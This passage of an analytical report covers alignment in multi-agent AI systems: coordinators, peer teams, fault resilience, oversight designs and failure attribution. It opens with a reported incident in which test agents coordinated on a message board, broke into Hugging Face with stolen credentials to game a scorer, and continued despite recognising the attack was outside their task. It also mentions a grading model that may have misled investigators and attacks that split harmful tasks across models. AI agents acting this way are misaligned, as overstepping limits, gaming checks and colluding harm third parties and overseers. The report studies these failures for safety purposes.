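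The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of a test of hacking skills that OpenAI ran on tens of thousands of agents. The agents were supposed to work separately, but some contacted each other through the message board that Chassang discusses. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents wrote and did between 7 and 13 July. They published their findings through METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

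About 1,200 agents used the board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some of the other 500 had finished their runs before it began, so the 533 agents that were active at the time and had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand are a better measure of how many held back. More than 90% of them joined, so at most about 50 stayed out. The tens of thousands of agents that never used the board are little evidence of how agents respond to such a group, since most of them probably never encountered it.

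Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The test's creators estimate that this is true of about 30% to 40% of its target programs. These agents looked for a way to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway, and hoped to learn how it worked from Hugging Face's systems. They wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. The answers they had found within hours of setting up the board would have been enough to pass.

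Some agents became coordinators without being appointed. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine agents in a random sample of 30 had received work traceable to it. Agents also developed rules for sharing equipment, such as announcing a plan and giving others time to veto it. Some gave up their own chance of passing to obtain information for the rest. The agents' considerable loyalty to one another did not protect Hugging Face.

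Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes one that acknowledged this but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Wijk and colleagues describe three agents that showed more restraint:

- One called the attack malicious and decided to stay out of it.
- Another held back from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials.
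- A third considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, worried that this would be manipulative, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Ethical concerns then kept the agents from pursuing the idea.

The third case shows that an objection can sometimes spread through a group, though the same agents who hesitated over an email were breaking into a company's computers. The investigators may have missed objections from other agents, because they often searched samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts for signs of how agents judged their own behaviour. The agent that stayed out of the attack did not prevent it. Activity dropped sharply early on 12 July, when many agents stopped running at the same time for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

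This incident is not a clean example of good agents forming a bad group, because some agents were already looking for ways to cheat before they found the board. About 95% of those in the attack were copies of one internal research model, so they probably shared the same inclinations, just as copies tend to make the same errors. The group greatly extended what those inclinations could lead to, because hundreds of agents could use what one discovered. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents achieved things together that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone.

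Training may have made the agents too willing to follow one another. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain situations, though the investigation did not examine whether this caused the behaviour. Carichon and colleagues had warned that excessive conformity could become more common as developers reward agents for collaborating.

The details may also be unreliable, because the investigators had too many records to read themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the attackers. They found that it sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

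### Whether alignment composes

Shen and colleagues conclude that alignment does not compose by default, meaning that a group of aligned agents may not itself be aligned. Großmann agrees, and argues that developers have to establish alignment again at each level, from agent to team to the surrounding society. A team that follows its owner's rules perfectly could still cause harm once it interacts with customers, competitors and public institutions.

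However, Großmann concedes that the experiments behind this claim use different notions of alignment, and that none shows the individual agents to be perfectly aligned before they interacted. He discusses four studies:

| Study | What it counts as alignment or tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues | An agent follows its own default opinion | Conformity can push a group towards the opposite opinion |
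| Shen and colleagues | An agent's work follows Claude's constitution | Teams do better business and score lower on ethics |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Agents have a shared cooperative goal | Private messages can lead to conflicting goals and worse joint results |
| Bajaj and colleagues | The same agents interact in a different order | The group can reach a very different decision |

Some of these results may not be bad. An agent that gives up its default opinion may have heard a good argument, and a group whose decision depends on who speaks first is unreliable but not necessarily harmful. Even in the study by Nakamura and colleagues, agents that discussed working against the group did not always do it.

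The concession also applies to the AI consultancies. Single Opus 4.1 agents writing a full proposal averaged 5.75 out of 7 on ethics, which is good but not perfect. A sceptic could say that the team only exposed weaknesses the model already had. An agent that prepares financial projections for the bank might do the same work if it received that subtask with no teammates. In that case, the way the manager divided the work would be to blame, not the interaction between the agents.

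Comparing single agents with teams is still useful even if neither behaves perfectly. For some models and tasks, the same model behaved worse in a team than alone, so a developer who had tested only the single agent would have been too optimistic about the team. Großmann similarly concludes from the four studies that safety training, individual preferences and shared goals do not necessarily produce good collective behaviour. Given the results for Opus 4.5 and the GPT models, the experiments do not show that every team of language models behaves worse.

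They also can't settle what would happen with perfectly aligned agents, because that depends partly on the rule. If every agent obeys the rule "never delete the customer database" no matter what messages it receives, the team will obey it too, because only an agent's own action could break it. The pair α and β is not a counterexample, because β makes a forbidden request when it receives a certain message.

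When a rule limits the combined result, agents can break it together even if each would pass a test on its own. If the company allows one payment reminder per customer per week, two agents can each send one to the same customer in the same week. To comply, they need a shared record of reminders or a way to divide the customers between them. *The Ineliminable Anchor* makes the same point about engineering in general, where accidents can result from interactions between controllers that all work as designed.

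Outsiders can exploit such gaps. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research in which an attacker split a harmful task into parts that looked harmless and gave them to different models, each of which was safe on its own. Better values in each model may not help if no model has enough information to identify the overall task. The coder that wrote "Overdue debt" at the top of the letter might have cared a great deal about customers' privacy, but nobody had told it that the heading would appear on the envelope.

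## Systems with and without a coordinator

A coordinator that read both the letter and the envelope might have noticed that anyone handling the mail would see the words "Overdue debt". It might also have missed the problem, or told every agent to use that heading. Researchers have compared teams with and without coordinators, but they have mostly measured how many tasks the teams complete, not how well they keep to people's values.

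### Five ways to organise the same work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic:

- **One agent** did the whole task.
- **Independent agents** worked separately in groups of three, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
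- **Peers**, also in groups of three, discussed the task for three rounds and settled on an answer.
- **A coordinator** divided the task among three agents, checked their results and could send them back to work for up to five rounds.
- **A mixture** had a coordinator but also let the agents message one another.

All five had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. The table shows how often each succeeded on four of the six sets, averaged over the models.

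| Task | One agent | Independent | Peers | Coordinator | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 61% | 63% | 60% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 66% | 62% | 62% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 44% | 49% | 51% | 51% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 33% | 28% | 35% |

Financial questions are easy to divide among agents. One can read the news about a merger while another searches company filings and a third estimates the effect on operations. Crafting a diorite wall does not split up naturally, because an agent just looks up the recipe, puts the stone on the grid and crafts the object. The coordinated team had one agent research the recipe and another check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third did necessary work. The agents' messages to each other also used computing that a single agent would have spent on the task.

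On web research, peers succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 32% for both a single agent and a coordinated team. On command-line tasks, a coordinator lowered success from 34% to 28%. No arrangement was best on every task set, and the gaps between peers and coordinated teams were mostly small. The software and command-line sets had only 20 tasks each, so small differences on them could be due to chance.

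The most reliable finding was that extra agents help less when one agent already does well. When a single agent's success rate was above about 45%, adding more tended to make results worse, although teams of peers still gained slightly on office work. As models improve, single agents will pass that threshold on more tasks, and developers will have less reason to use a team to improve accuracy.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that picked the best arrangement in 87% of the cases held back for testing. They then tried it on three newer models, using only the web research tasks. The formula predicted that the mixture would be best for all three, but it was not the best for any of them. Peers and coordinated teams tied at 48% with GPT-5.2. Peers led 50% to 44% with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and coordinated teams led 48% to 40% with Gemini 3.0 Flash. This check is not an independent replication,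 because the same researchers ran it on one of their six sets of tasks.

### What "error amplification" measures

The same study reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and coordinated teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra computing results from failures of coordination. They are not ratios of failure rates, since a single agent failed on more than half of the tasks and no team could fail even twice as often.

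| Measure | One agent | Independent | Peers | Coordinator | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks failed | 53% | 63% | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| Failures relative to one agent | 1 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Reported error amplification | 1 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Rounds of reasoning per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |

The second row follows from the first. The first row probably covers only four of the six sets, since the single agent's average matches its mean on those four. Peers have a much higher amplification figure than coordinated teams but failed slightly less often. The measure is hard to interpret because independent agents have the highest figure, even though they don't coordinate and so had no coordination failures. When Kim and colleagues used all their measures together to predict success, error amplification had no significant effect of its own.

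The same study found that independent agents failed to use information established earlier in 24.1% of cases, compared with 11.2% for peers and 8.3% for coordinated teams. This result bears more directly on the billing team, because the rule against revealing a customer's debt is information of this kind. But a coordinator can pass on such a rule only if it has the rule and recognizes that it applies.

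A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simpler account of what a coordinator adds. Suppose n agents each do one part of a job, each part is wrong with probability p, errors are independent, and a single surviving error spoils the job. If nobody checks the parts, the job fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is never more than n times p. If a coordinator catches and repairs each error with probability d, the job fails with probability

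1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

With three agents, p = 10% and d = 75%, the failure rate drops from 27.1% to 7.3%. In this model, the failure rate of three agents is at most three times that of one. The paper presents the figure of 17.2 alongside the theorem, but that figure comes from teams of three, so it must measure something else.

The model leaves out the coordinator's own mistakes. If the coordinator ruins the job with probability e regardless of what the agents do, the failure rate becomes

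1 − (1 − e)(1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

In the example, the team is better off without a coordinator once e exceeds about 21%. Below that, the team still cannot be more reliable than its coordinator.

### Teams with a faulty agent

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent in a team faulty and measured how much worse the team did. They used six existing systems, built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Two were chains, in which each agent hands its work to the next, two were teams of equals, and two were hierarchies with a higher-level agent. They either rewrote an agent's instructions so that it made subtle errors, or intercepted its messages and put errors into a fifth of the lines.

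Performance fell by an average of 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in flat teams and 23.7% in chains across programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and text evaluation. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchies (12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods) without explaining the difference. Hierarchies were the most resilient under both methods.

The hierarchical systems may have done better because of redundancy rather than the hierarchy itself. Their higher-level agent received several answers to the same question, so a sound answer could replace a faulty one. In the chains, the faulty agent was the only one writing code. Chains might have done much better with three coders, and hierarchies worse with only one. The six systems also differed in the number of agents and the agents' roles.

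In their main comparison, Huang and colleagues always put the fault in an agent that did the work, not in the one that assigned or judged it. They then tested faults in agents that hand out tasks. In one coding system, the team scored 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. In another, it scored 29.3 when the agent that followed instructions was faulty and 25.3 when the agent that gave them was. Agents told to follow instructions had trouble recognising bad ones. These results support the worry that a coordinator is a single point of failure, although neither system was a hierarchy.

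The researchers also tried two repairs. One told every agent that it could challenge the work it received. The other added an inspector that read and corrected every message. These are the scores of a chain of three agents that scored 76.2 on programming without faults:

| Safeguard | Faulty instructions | Altered messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Every agent may challenge | 70.7 | 72.0 |
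| An inspector corrects messages | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 75.0 | 73.8 |

The inspector is a coordinator. Permission to challenge requires no new central agent, yet it recovered 83% of the loss in one case and 88% in the other. A team can therefore get much of the benefit of checking without a coordinator, at least on programming tasks where the checkers can recognise a bug.

Agents did not always catch errors. In one example, they found a bug in a piece of code but accepted the same code once a comment said the bug had been fixed. Huang and colleagues also observed that agents often overlook errors in subjective tasks, which have no strict standard of correctness. Questions about fairness or privacy can also lack such a standard, so a safeguard that works well on code may be much weaker for them.

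### Success at a task and alignment

Neither comparison measured alignment. In the consultancies that Shen and colleagues studied, where researchers did score ethics, the team's structure made little difference.

A coordinator could still help with rules that apply to the combined result, such as the limit of one payment reminder a week. It can count the reminders, compare the letter with the envelope, request a missing approval or stop the work.

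The same position lets a coordinator do more damage than any other agent. If the planner wrongly believes that customers have agreed to receive reminders at work, it may give every agent instructions based on that belief, and their agreement with one another will hide the mistake. An attacker can also misdirect the other agents by influencing only the planner.

A coordinator can also become overloaded. Ten peers form 45 pairs that may need to talk. A coordinator reduces this to ten channels, but every message then passes through one agent. If 50 agents each send it a 2,000-word report, it must read 100,000 words a round. It will have to rely on summaries, and a summary can leave out the sentence about the envelope. Kim and colleagues estimated from their data that the total number of reasoning rounds grows faster than the number of agents, reaching about 69 with six agents and 157 with ten.

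A weaker model can coordinate stronger ones. Kim and colleagues tested teams on web research, each mixing strong and weak models from one of three companies. For all three companies, teams with a weak coordinator and strong workers did better than teams with a strong coordinator and weak workers, by at most five percentage points. This is encouraging for owners who want a simple, well-understood coordinator, but the workers in these tests were not trying to deceive it.

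A team without a coordinator can also fail when a single communication link breaks. In *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?*, Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017) studied agents that each choose their actions in response to what the others do. They proved that if one agent loses contact with just one other, the system can end up in an arbitrarily bad state. This can happen even if the two agents barely affect each other, and however the agent allows for the missing information. The danger depends on the structure of the problem, and they also found a few limited settings in which lost contact does no harm. Their agents are mathematical players, not language models.

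### Separate roles in Artificial Organisations

Rules that developers set before the system starts can do some of a coordinator's work. Companies use such rules when they bar employees from approving their own payment requests. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) applies the same idea to a team of language-model agents that writes documents. Its design assumes that any agent may be unreliable and gives the agents different information so that they can check one another.

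| Agent | Job | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Composer | Writes and revises drafts | Sources, assignment and earlier feedback |
| Corroborator | Checks every claim against the sources | Sources, assignment and draft |
| Critic | Scores the draft's quality | Assignment and draft, but not the sources |
| Commutator | Decides where each project goes | Project requests and the document catalogue |

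Three more agents talk to the user, organise documents and shorten long message histories. The Corroborator rejects a draft if any claim lacks support. Drafts that pass go to the Critic, which scores them from 0 to 100. A score of 85 or more normally ends the work, and a lower score sends the draft back to the Composer with comments.

Waites hides the sources from the Critic because a reader who knows that good evidence exists may forgive a text that fails to present it. The system enforces this by giving the Critic no function for retrieving source documents, and no instruction can add one. But the separation may be incomplete. According to one passage, the Critic can open feedback documents, including the Corroborator's reports, which may quote the sources.

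A similar reviewer could help the billing team. If it saw only the outside of the finished envelope, it could notice the words "Overdue debt" without knowing how the agents had divided the work. It would not see card numbers in a log, so another reviewer would need access to the logs. The developer has to foresee which parts of the work a reviewer must see to catch each problem.

The design still has a coordinator, because the Commutator routes projects and can split up tasks. The fixed rules limit the effects of its bad decisions but do not replace it.

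### What the trials found

The system worked on 474 small projects, mostly short documents or sections of documents. It completed 69% of them, 18% failed, and users or the system abandoned the other 13%. The Corroborator checked 733 documents and judged that 52% contained at least one unsupported claim.

Waites takes the nearly even split between acceptance and rejection as a sign that the Corroborator was telling good drafts from bad, but random verdicts would also produce a nearly even split. Measuring the Corroborator's accuracy would require checking a sample of its verdicts against the sources and counting both the false claims it passed and the true ones it rejected.

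Across 98 projects with a full set of scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 24.9 points between the first draft and the last. The increase is partly a result of the procedure, which revises each draft until the Critic gives it a high score. A person who had not seen the scores would be better able to judge whether the documents had improved or the Composer had only learned to raise the Critic's scores.

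One series of drafts gives better evidence that the checks could work. The system was writing about its own memory, and the Corroborator rejected six projects in a row. One draft claimed that the system tracked where every piece of information came from, but the documentation described no such mechanism. Another claimed that the system routinely consulted earlier work, based on a single case in which a user had told it to. The drafts passed only after people improved the documentation.

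In another project, the assignment was impossible. The Composer had to summarise the main themes and concepts of a literature review, but the document it received was a search transcript with titles, authors and short snippets from a partly failed search. It produced five drafts:

1. The first invented themes and frameworks, and the Corroborator rejected it.
2. The second pointed out the mismatch and asked for clarification. The Corroborator rejected this too.
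3. The third listed the available titles and authors. Its claims had support, but the Critic gave it 28 because it was not the summary requested.
4. The fourth refused to invent a summary and offered four alternatives. The Critic gave it 85.
5. The fifth developed the refusal and added ways to prevent such assignments. It scored 92.

According to Waites, nobody had instructed the agents to refuse or given them an individual incentive to do so, but the Composer's instructions forbade fabrication, and all the agents were told to admit uncertainty instead of making things up. The Critic then scored refusal higher than a bare list of titles. The agents also had access to the paper's theory of institutions while they worked. In an earlier case, agents moved towards refusal without that theory, but that case did not isolate the cause either.

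The result is still useful because it includes a case where an instruction alone was not enough. The Composer broke its instruction in the first draft, and the Corroborator caught it. The trials had no comparison group, so they do not show whether one agent reviewing its own drafts five times would have done as well. All the agents were Claude 4.5 models, so a writer and its checker may have shared blind spots. People supervised the system throughout, and Waites does not extend the findings to unsupervised use.

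### Market rules, reputation and audits

Separate roles are harder to impose on agents that belong to many owners, because no developer controls them all. Such agents may also become dangerous as a group before any of them is dangerous alone. A group with complementary skills could have general abilities that none of its members has, and testing each member separately would not reveal this.

A possible response is a sandbox economy, a marketplace in which agents trade services under shared rules. An impermeable sandbox prevents anything the agents do inside it from affecting the outside world, while a semi-permeable one lets some actions through under set conditions. For example, an agent might be free to buy a translation from another agent but need approval to send it to a customer.

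Market rules, reputation and audits would serve different purposes there. A market rule could require an agent to pay a deposit before handling customer data and forfeit it after a leak. A reputation system would record how agents had behaved, so that others could avoid those that had behaved badly. Auditors would need transaction records to find out what had happened and who was responsible.

Reputation and audits work only in combination. Suppose an agent can earn ten weeks' income by secretly selling a customer's data. If auditors detect the sale with probability q and the marketplace then excludes the agent for a year, the expected penalty is 52q weeks' income, so cheating pays unless q is above about 19%. But if the owner can return under a new name for two weeks' income, cheating pays even if detection is certain. The marketplace therefore has to verify who owns each agent or demand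 a deposit larger than the possible gain.

Good ratings also reflect only what the raters care about. A debt collector and a letter-writing agent may give each other excellent reviews even if their letters reveal people's debts to the neighbours. The neighbours take no part in the transaction, so they leave no rating. An audit can cover them, but only if the people who write its rules think to include harm to outsiders.

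### Chai's three levels of human intervention

Chai gives the most explicit account of what must remain under human control. In this design, modules are meant to behave well because they lose resources when they behave badly, and people intervene at three levels.

| Level | What people decide | How often | Chai's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Which modules exist, what they do and where their boundaries lie | Rarely | A constitution |
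| Parameters | Which modules support or restrain which others, and how strongly | Occasionally | Legislation |
| Monitoring | Whether the balance among the modules has become unhealthy | Continuously | Regulation |

Chai argues that the system cannot learn its own structure, because the structure determines what there is to learn. For example, a system that merges reasoning and knowledge into one module cannot detect a conflict between an inference and a recorded fact.

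At the second level, a designer might set the strength of the rules module's restraining influence on the exploration module to 0.3. The system then adjusts these strengths through experience, which fits poorly with Chai's claim that none of the three levels can be delegated to the system. If the adjustments weaken the restraint, people have to notice and restore it.

To catch such changes, people monitor how resources and links shift over time, not individual outputs. One warning sign is a module that takes a growing share of resources without improving performance. Another is a set of links that has moved far from the original design for no clear reason. People can correct the system only if they can see the balance among modules, drift produces a signal, and the system responds predictably when they change its settings.

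These indicators could all look normal while the system leaks card numbers, if the leak does not affect any module's score. Chai accepts that people will still have to correct some individual outputs. For a billing team, that means inspecting logs and letters as well as each agent's budget.

Chai calls human oversight "a permanent structural requirement", even in a mature system, because designers have biases, competition can settle into a stable but harmful pattern, and circumstances change. Chai cites the 2008 financial crisis, when market institutions had failed to keep up with new financial products. Chai also claims that any system without oversight eventually drifts beyond its design, but offers no proof or experiment. A system with fixed parts might not drift at all, though it would still need oversight if the law changed.

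### Who writes the rules, measures and halts

In each of these designs, people or organisations keep some authority over the whole, but they hold it in different places.

| Design | Who writes the rules | Who measures the results | Who can halt the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team with a coordinator | The developer, and the coordinator for each task | The coordinator | The coordinator or the owner |
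| Peers with a fixed procedure | The developer | The peers | The owner |
| Waites's writing team | The developer | The Corroborator and the Critic | The user |
| Sandbox economy | The marketplace's operator | Trading partners and auditors | The operator, within the marketplace |
| Chai's modules | The designer, though the system adjusts some links | The competition, with people watching | The people who run it |

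It is easiest to overestimate an owner's power to halt a team of agents when the team has no coordinator. If an owner sends a stop message to 20 peers and each independently obeys it 99% of the time, all 20 stop only about 82% of the time. An owner who controls the agents' computers and passwords can cut them off without their cooperation, but a marketplace operator usually cannot. The operator can block an agent's trades, but the agent may keep running on its owner's machines, and nobody can recall customer data that has already left the marketplace.

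## Testing the system as a whole

Some damage cannot be undone, so a system's owner needs to find its faults before using it. Since some faults appear only when agents work together, the owner has to test the whole system and then work out which part caused any failure.

### Same model, different arrangement

The basic experiment gives the same task to a team of agents and to a single agent running on the same model. If their average behavior differs over many runs, the cause is the arrangement of the agents rather than the model.

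Usefulness and conformity to the reference standard need separate scores. A billing team that never merges a patch won't leak card numbers through its code, so a safety score alone could rank it above teams that do useful work. Shen and colleagues kept their business and ethics scores separate for this reason. They also tried to make the comparison fair to the single agent. For example, a lone coder got more rounds of work than each coder in a team because it had to write the whole program.

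Researchers have measured collective alignment in at least three ways:

| What they measure | What they compare it with | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The team's finished work | A written standard | Harm the standard doesn't mention |
| The team's behaviour | A single agent's behaviour | Mistakes that both make |
| The group's balance of opinion over time | The opinion the group would naturally settle on | Whether that opinion is right |

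Shen and colleagues used the written standard. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) uses the single agent as its target, on the grounds that it shows how a fully informed, aligned decision-maker would weigh the trade-offs. In the sepsis task, however, the goal would then be to treat nearly every patient.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tracks opinion in groups of 50 agents that each support one of two views. It runs each group 25 times from each of seven starting splits. With one model and one pair of views, the starting split could lead the group to settle against its own leaning, but this did not happen with another model and the same pair. A test that always began from an even split could have missed the problem.

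*Alignment Backfire* (2026) criticizes existing benchmarks for scoring agents individually, even in scenarios with several of them. For the billing team, such a benchmark would score the coder's and reviewer's messages without looking at the envelope.

### Checking the grader

The language models that graded the consultancy's proposals could have scored a text differently because of its length or cautious wording, or scored their own writing too highly. Shen and colleagues averaged the scores of seven models from different providers and had them summarise each proposal before grading it. They then compared the grades with human judgements.

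People rated 74 proposals on a four-level scale. They did not know whether a team or a single agent had written a proposal, or what score the automated grader had given it. They were told to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, so a disclaimer earned no credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38. The automated grader gave them 0.85 and 0.42.

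The rank correlation between the human and automated scores was 0.566, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the proposals and about 0 would mean unrelated ones. This moderate correlation is enough to support a finding that two averages differ widely, as long as the grader's errors don't favour one side, but it is too weak to show which of two similar proposals is better.

Only one person rated each proposal, so nobody can tell how much of the mismatch comes from the grader rather than from differences among people. The raters were also crowdworkers, not ethicists. The software tasks didn't need this check, because the researchers could count the false articles and missed sepsis cases.

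The researchers also repeated the comparison without refusals, which had accounted for 22% of the ethics gap. In the human-rated sample, leaving them out barely changed the single agents' average, from 0.72 to 0.70, and raised the correlation to 0.65. But if single agents refuse the worst requests, leaving out refusals can bias the comparison, because their remaining proposals come from milder tasks. Shen and colleagues therefore also compared proposals within the same task, and the gap remained.

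### A more cautious model or a better team

An upgrade can make a model more cautious everywhere, or it can specifically improve how the model behaves in a team. To separate the two effects, Shen and colleagues fitted a regression of the form

score = β₀ + β₁ · team + β₂ · new + β₃ · team · new.

Here "team" is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, and "new" is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. β₀ is the old single agent's score, which can differ between consultancy tasks. β₁ is the gap between team and single agent with the old model, β₂ is the upgrade's effect on a single agent, and β₃ is its additional effect on a team. The gap with the new model is therefore β₁ + β₃. These are the results for ethics:

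| Setting | β₁ | β₂ | β₃ | Gap with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | +0.066 | +0.438 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | +0.024 | +0.147 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | +0.213 | 0.000 | −0.142 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, β₃ is much larger than β₂. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that the benefits of training a model better can sometimes carry over to teams.

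Scores cannot exceed 1, which makes this less certain. Single Opus 4.1 agents averaged 0.85 in the human-rated sample, so in the consultancy they probably had room to gain only about 0.15, while teams gained 0.504. A model that had become more cautious everywhere could therefore also produce a positive β₃.

### Tracing a failure to one step

Once a test shows that a team has failed, someone has to find out where it went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call an agent's action a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one, and adjusting the later actions to fit, would turn the failed run into a success. If there are several such errors, they attribute the failure to the earliest.

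Three experts spent 84 hours applying this definition to 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

The researchers then asked language models to find the same errors. The models named the agent most accurately (53.5% correct) when they read the whole log at once, and the step most accurately (14.2%) when they read one step at a time. Random guessing would have found the step about 11.6% of the time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy was close to zero. But when results were combined across many failures of one system, all the methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. An owner could use such a count to decide which component to repair first.

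Later methods are much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps used information from which earlier steps, then follows suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one failed run, one agent retrieved a table of films, another left out a film when comparing two lists, and a later step reported the wrong total. The method traced the error to the comparison, because the table had contained the missing film.

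On the same 184 failures, Deng and colleagues report identifying the responsible agent with up to 72.3% accuracy and the faulty step with up to 52.7%. With the same newer model, the three 2025 methods reached at most 62.5% and 31.5%, so better models explain only part of the improvement. Even the best result for steps is wrong nearly half the time.

### Planted errors are easier to find

Researchers can avoid much of the expert labour by planting errors themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs built this way. Its makers inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, so the cause of each failure is known. On 300 of the benchmark's text runs, Deng and colleagues' method found the step with the error up to 80.3% of the time.

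Scores on planted errors can be misleading. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words of individual steps. The classifier had no access to the task or the rest of the run, so it could not check whether a claim contradicted an earlier step. It still found the planted error in all 311 runs of one system and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another, because the planted errors had recognisable wording.

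A different benchmark contains both planted and natural failures. On this one, a similar classifier and GPT-4.1 had the same overall accuracy, but for different reasons:

| Method | Planted errors | Natural errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads one step | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1, which reads every step so far | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

Some of the difference may come from subject matter, since all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural failures came from other kinds of task. The audit also doesn't show that Deng and colleagues' method relied on wording. But their result of 52.7% on natural failures is a better guide to ordinary use than their 80.3% on planted ones.

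### When several components share the blame

An owner who suspects a component is at fault can remove it or replace it with one known to work, then run the team again. Replacing it usually makes the cause easier to identify. Removing the billing team's reviewer, for example, also changes which components communicate with each other and frees computing time for the rest, so a different result might have nothing to do with the reviewer's judgement.

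Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so one rerun is weak evidence. Suppose the team fails in 12 of 20 runs, and in 5 of 20 after the owner replaces the reviewer. The observed failure rate has fallen by 35 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval for that drop runs from about 6 to 64 points.

Interactions between agents make it unclear which one to blame, even with unlimited reruns. Correcting either coder's work would have kept "Overdue debt" off the envelope, so each coder seems fully responsible. The planner could also have prevented the leak by passing on the privacy rule. Zhang and colleagues' definition would blame the planner because it acted first, though changing the envelope might be the easiest repair.

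Replacing one agent at a time can also miss the cause of a failure. If two agents each copy card numbers to the same log, correcting only one leaves the leak in place, so the test identifies neither as a cause. The owner would have to replace agents in pairs, which takes many more runs in a large team.

Experts also disagree about what a team should have done. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts separately marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and 56.1% were marked by only one expert. For example, an expert who expects an agent to search the web first will object to a step that another expert accepts.

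Annotators agree more often when the question is narrower. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), they looked for the earliest mistake responsible for a failure and ignored mistakes that the agent later repaired. At least two of the three annotators agreed on 98.2% of runs from one set of tasks and 91.9% of runs from a harder set of software tasks. Using a single label makes scoring easier, but it can't show that two coding agents and a planning agent all contributed to the same leak.

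When several agents can be at fault, giving partial credit can make blaming all of them look as accurate as trying to identify the faulty ones. On a benchmark where more than one agent could be at fault, Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent every time scored 49.2% with partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set of faulty agents counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

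An owner can also keep the same agents and change only what they know or are allowed to do. *Aligning AI Teams* concludes from its experiments that agents need to know the whole system's safety goals and have the authority to pursue them. To test this on the billing team, the owner could tell the coders the privacy rule in one set of runs, let them block a mailing in another, and do both in a third.

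### Recovery and silent drift

A test of one task cannot show whether a team of agents will stay aligned for months. The owner has to run the team for many rounds, plant faults along the way, such as a single patch that logs card numbers, and measure how long the team takes to recover. The owner would record whether anyone caught the fault, how many rounds this took, and whether other agents had built on the bad code in the meantime. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) warns that agents can fail silently and that the effects of an early bad decision can appear many steps later, so the test has to continue well after the fault.

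A team can recover quickly from a fault and still return to the wrong standard. In the earlier model of monthly audits, violations settle at a level that depends partly on the auditor's error about the rules. If a planted fault pushes violations above this level and each audit removes half of the departure the auditor sees, the excess halves every month, so 10 extra points fall below 1 point after four months.

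A team recovers just as quickly with an auditor that has come to accept some violations as with an accurate one, but it settles at a higher level of violations. Recovery speed therefore does not reveal this drift. To detect it, the owner needs to score the team at regular intervals on a fixed set of cases with known answers that the components cannot edit.

Changes in resource shares can give an earlier warning than planted faults. In the earlier example, the rules module's share of the budget fell from 50% to 0.7% over 500 rounds. If checking every answer takes 10% of the budget, the module can catch every planted leak until about round 220, when its share drops below 10%. By round 300 it can check just under half of the answers, and by round 500 about one in 15. Tests with planted faults would therefore miss the decline for about 220 rounds, though a record of the shares would show it from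 the start.

Chai argues that clear module boundaries and tracked budgets make it possible to audit each module's contribution. But a budget shows only what a module consumes. A rules module with half the budget may still approve bad answers, so the owner needs to check both its budget and its decisions.

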